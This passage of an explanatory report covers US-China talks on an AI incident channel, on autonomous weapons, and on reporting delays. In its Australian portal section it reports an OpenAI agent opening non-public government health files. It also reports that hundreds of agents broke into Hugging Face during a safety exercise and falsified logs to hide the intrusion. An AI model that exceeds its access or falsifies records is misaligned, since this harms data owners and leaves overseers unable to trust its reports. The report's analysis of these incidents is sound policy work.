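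A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. It works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia among the three opposed. The Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. Most of the debate has been about law and who may decide to kill. A treaty that required human approval for attacks would also slow an automatic exchange of fire.

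### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi appeared serious about an AI hotline when he met Biden in California in 2023. But at talks in Switzerland the next year, Chinese officials treated the American fear of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to the export controls on computer chips. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally suspected that any American proposal for limits was "a trap". The Trump administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

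On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China confirmed the agreement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither government said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

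The two sides also agreed to a separate dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They had already held a first round that month as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This arrangement brings officials together, but it may also tempt them to trade safety for concessions on tariffs or chips.

Another result of the summit, a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' armed forces, may matter more for an accident between warships. China's foreign ministry said the countries would sign it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A captain who has just seen a drone boat open fire needs to reach the other navy, and a channel designed for hacking incidents may not connect him to it.

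The channel was still being set up in November, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a speech that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account was vaguer and quoted Xi as saying that AI should remain under human control. Nobody has explained what makes an action major. Firing an automatic gun to defend a ship would probably not count, though the gun could still shoot at the wrong aircraft.

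Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* found that the Chinese account included no binding agreement on AI. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. By early December there was no public report of anyone using the AI-incident channel.

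Before the planned US-China channel for AI incidents can work, both governments have to decide what to report. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would first need a domestic rule requiring AI companies to disclose serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to do it. Real warnings may get lost among hundreds of minor ones if the threshold is too low, but a high threshold could leave a government with no duty to report a small intrusion that the other side could mistake for the start of an attack.

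### The Australian portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal that held health data. The government was told in September. The incident was civilian and caused no diplomatic crisis, but a delay of about three months would make almost any crisis channel useless.

The delay matters so much because several people have to act before a warning reaches the officials investigating the intrusion. The company must notice that its agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't, and then tell its own government. That government must decide that the incident is serious and contact the other government, where somebody has to pass the message to the investigators. If each of these four steps independently works in time in 80 per cent of cases, all four will do so in only 41 per cent. A faster telephone line between the capitals would improve only the third step,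 the contact between governments.

Even an honest company may not be able to explain what happened. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. A government would want to show logs to a suspicious rival as evidence.

Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing could reassure the other if an agent got into sensitive infrastructure in either country. In the earlier example, silence raised the chance of an attack to 33 per cent. Chinese investigators who found an American agent in a power company's network would face the same silence from the first day, and might have to decide how to respond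 long before the agent's owner knew there was anything to report.

Armed forces own their weapons, so a government doesn't have to wait for a company to report an accident before it notifies a rival. The notice may still be slow. India and Pakistan had a hotline when India accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in 2022, but India took two days to admit it.
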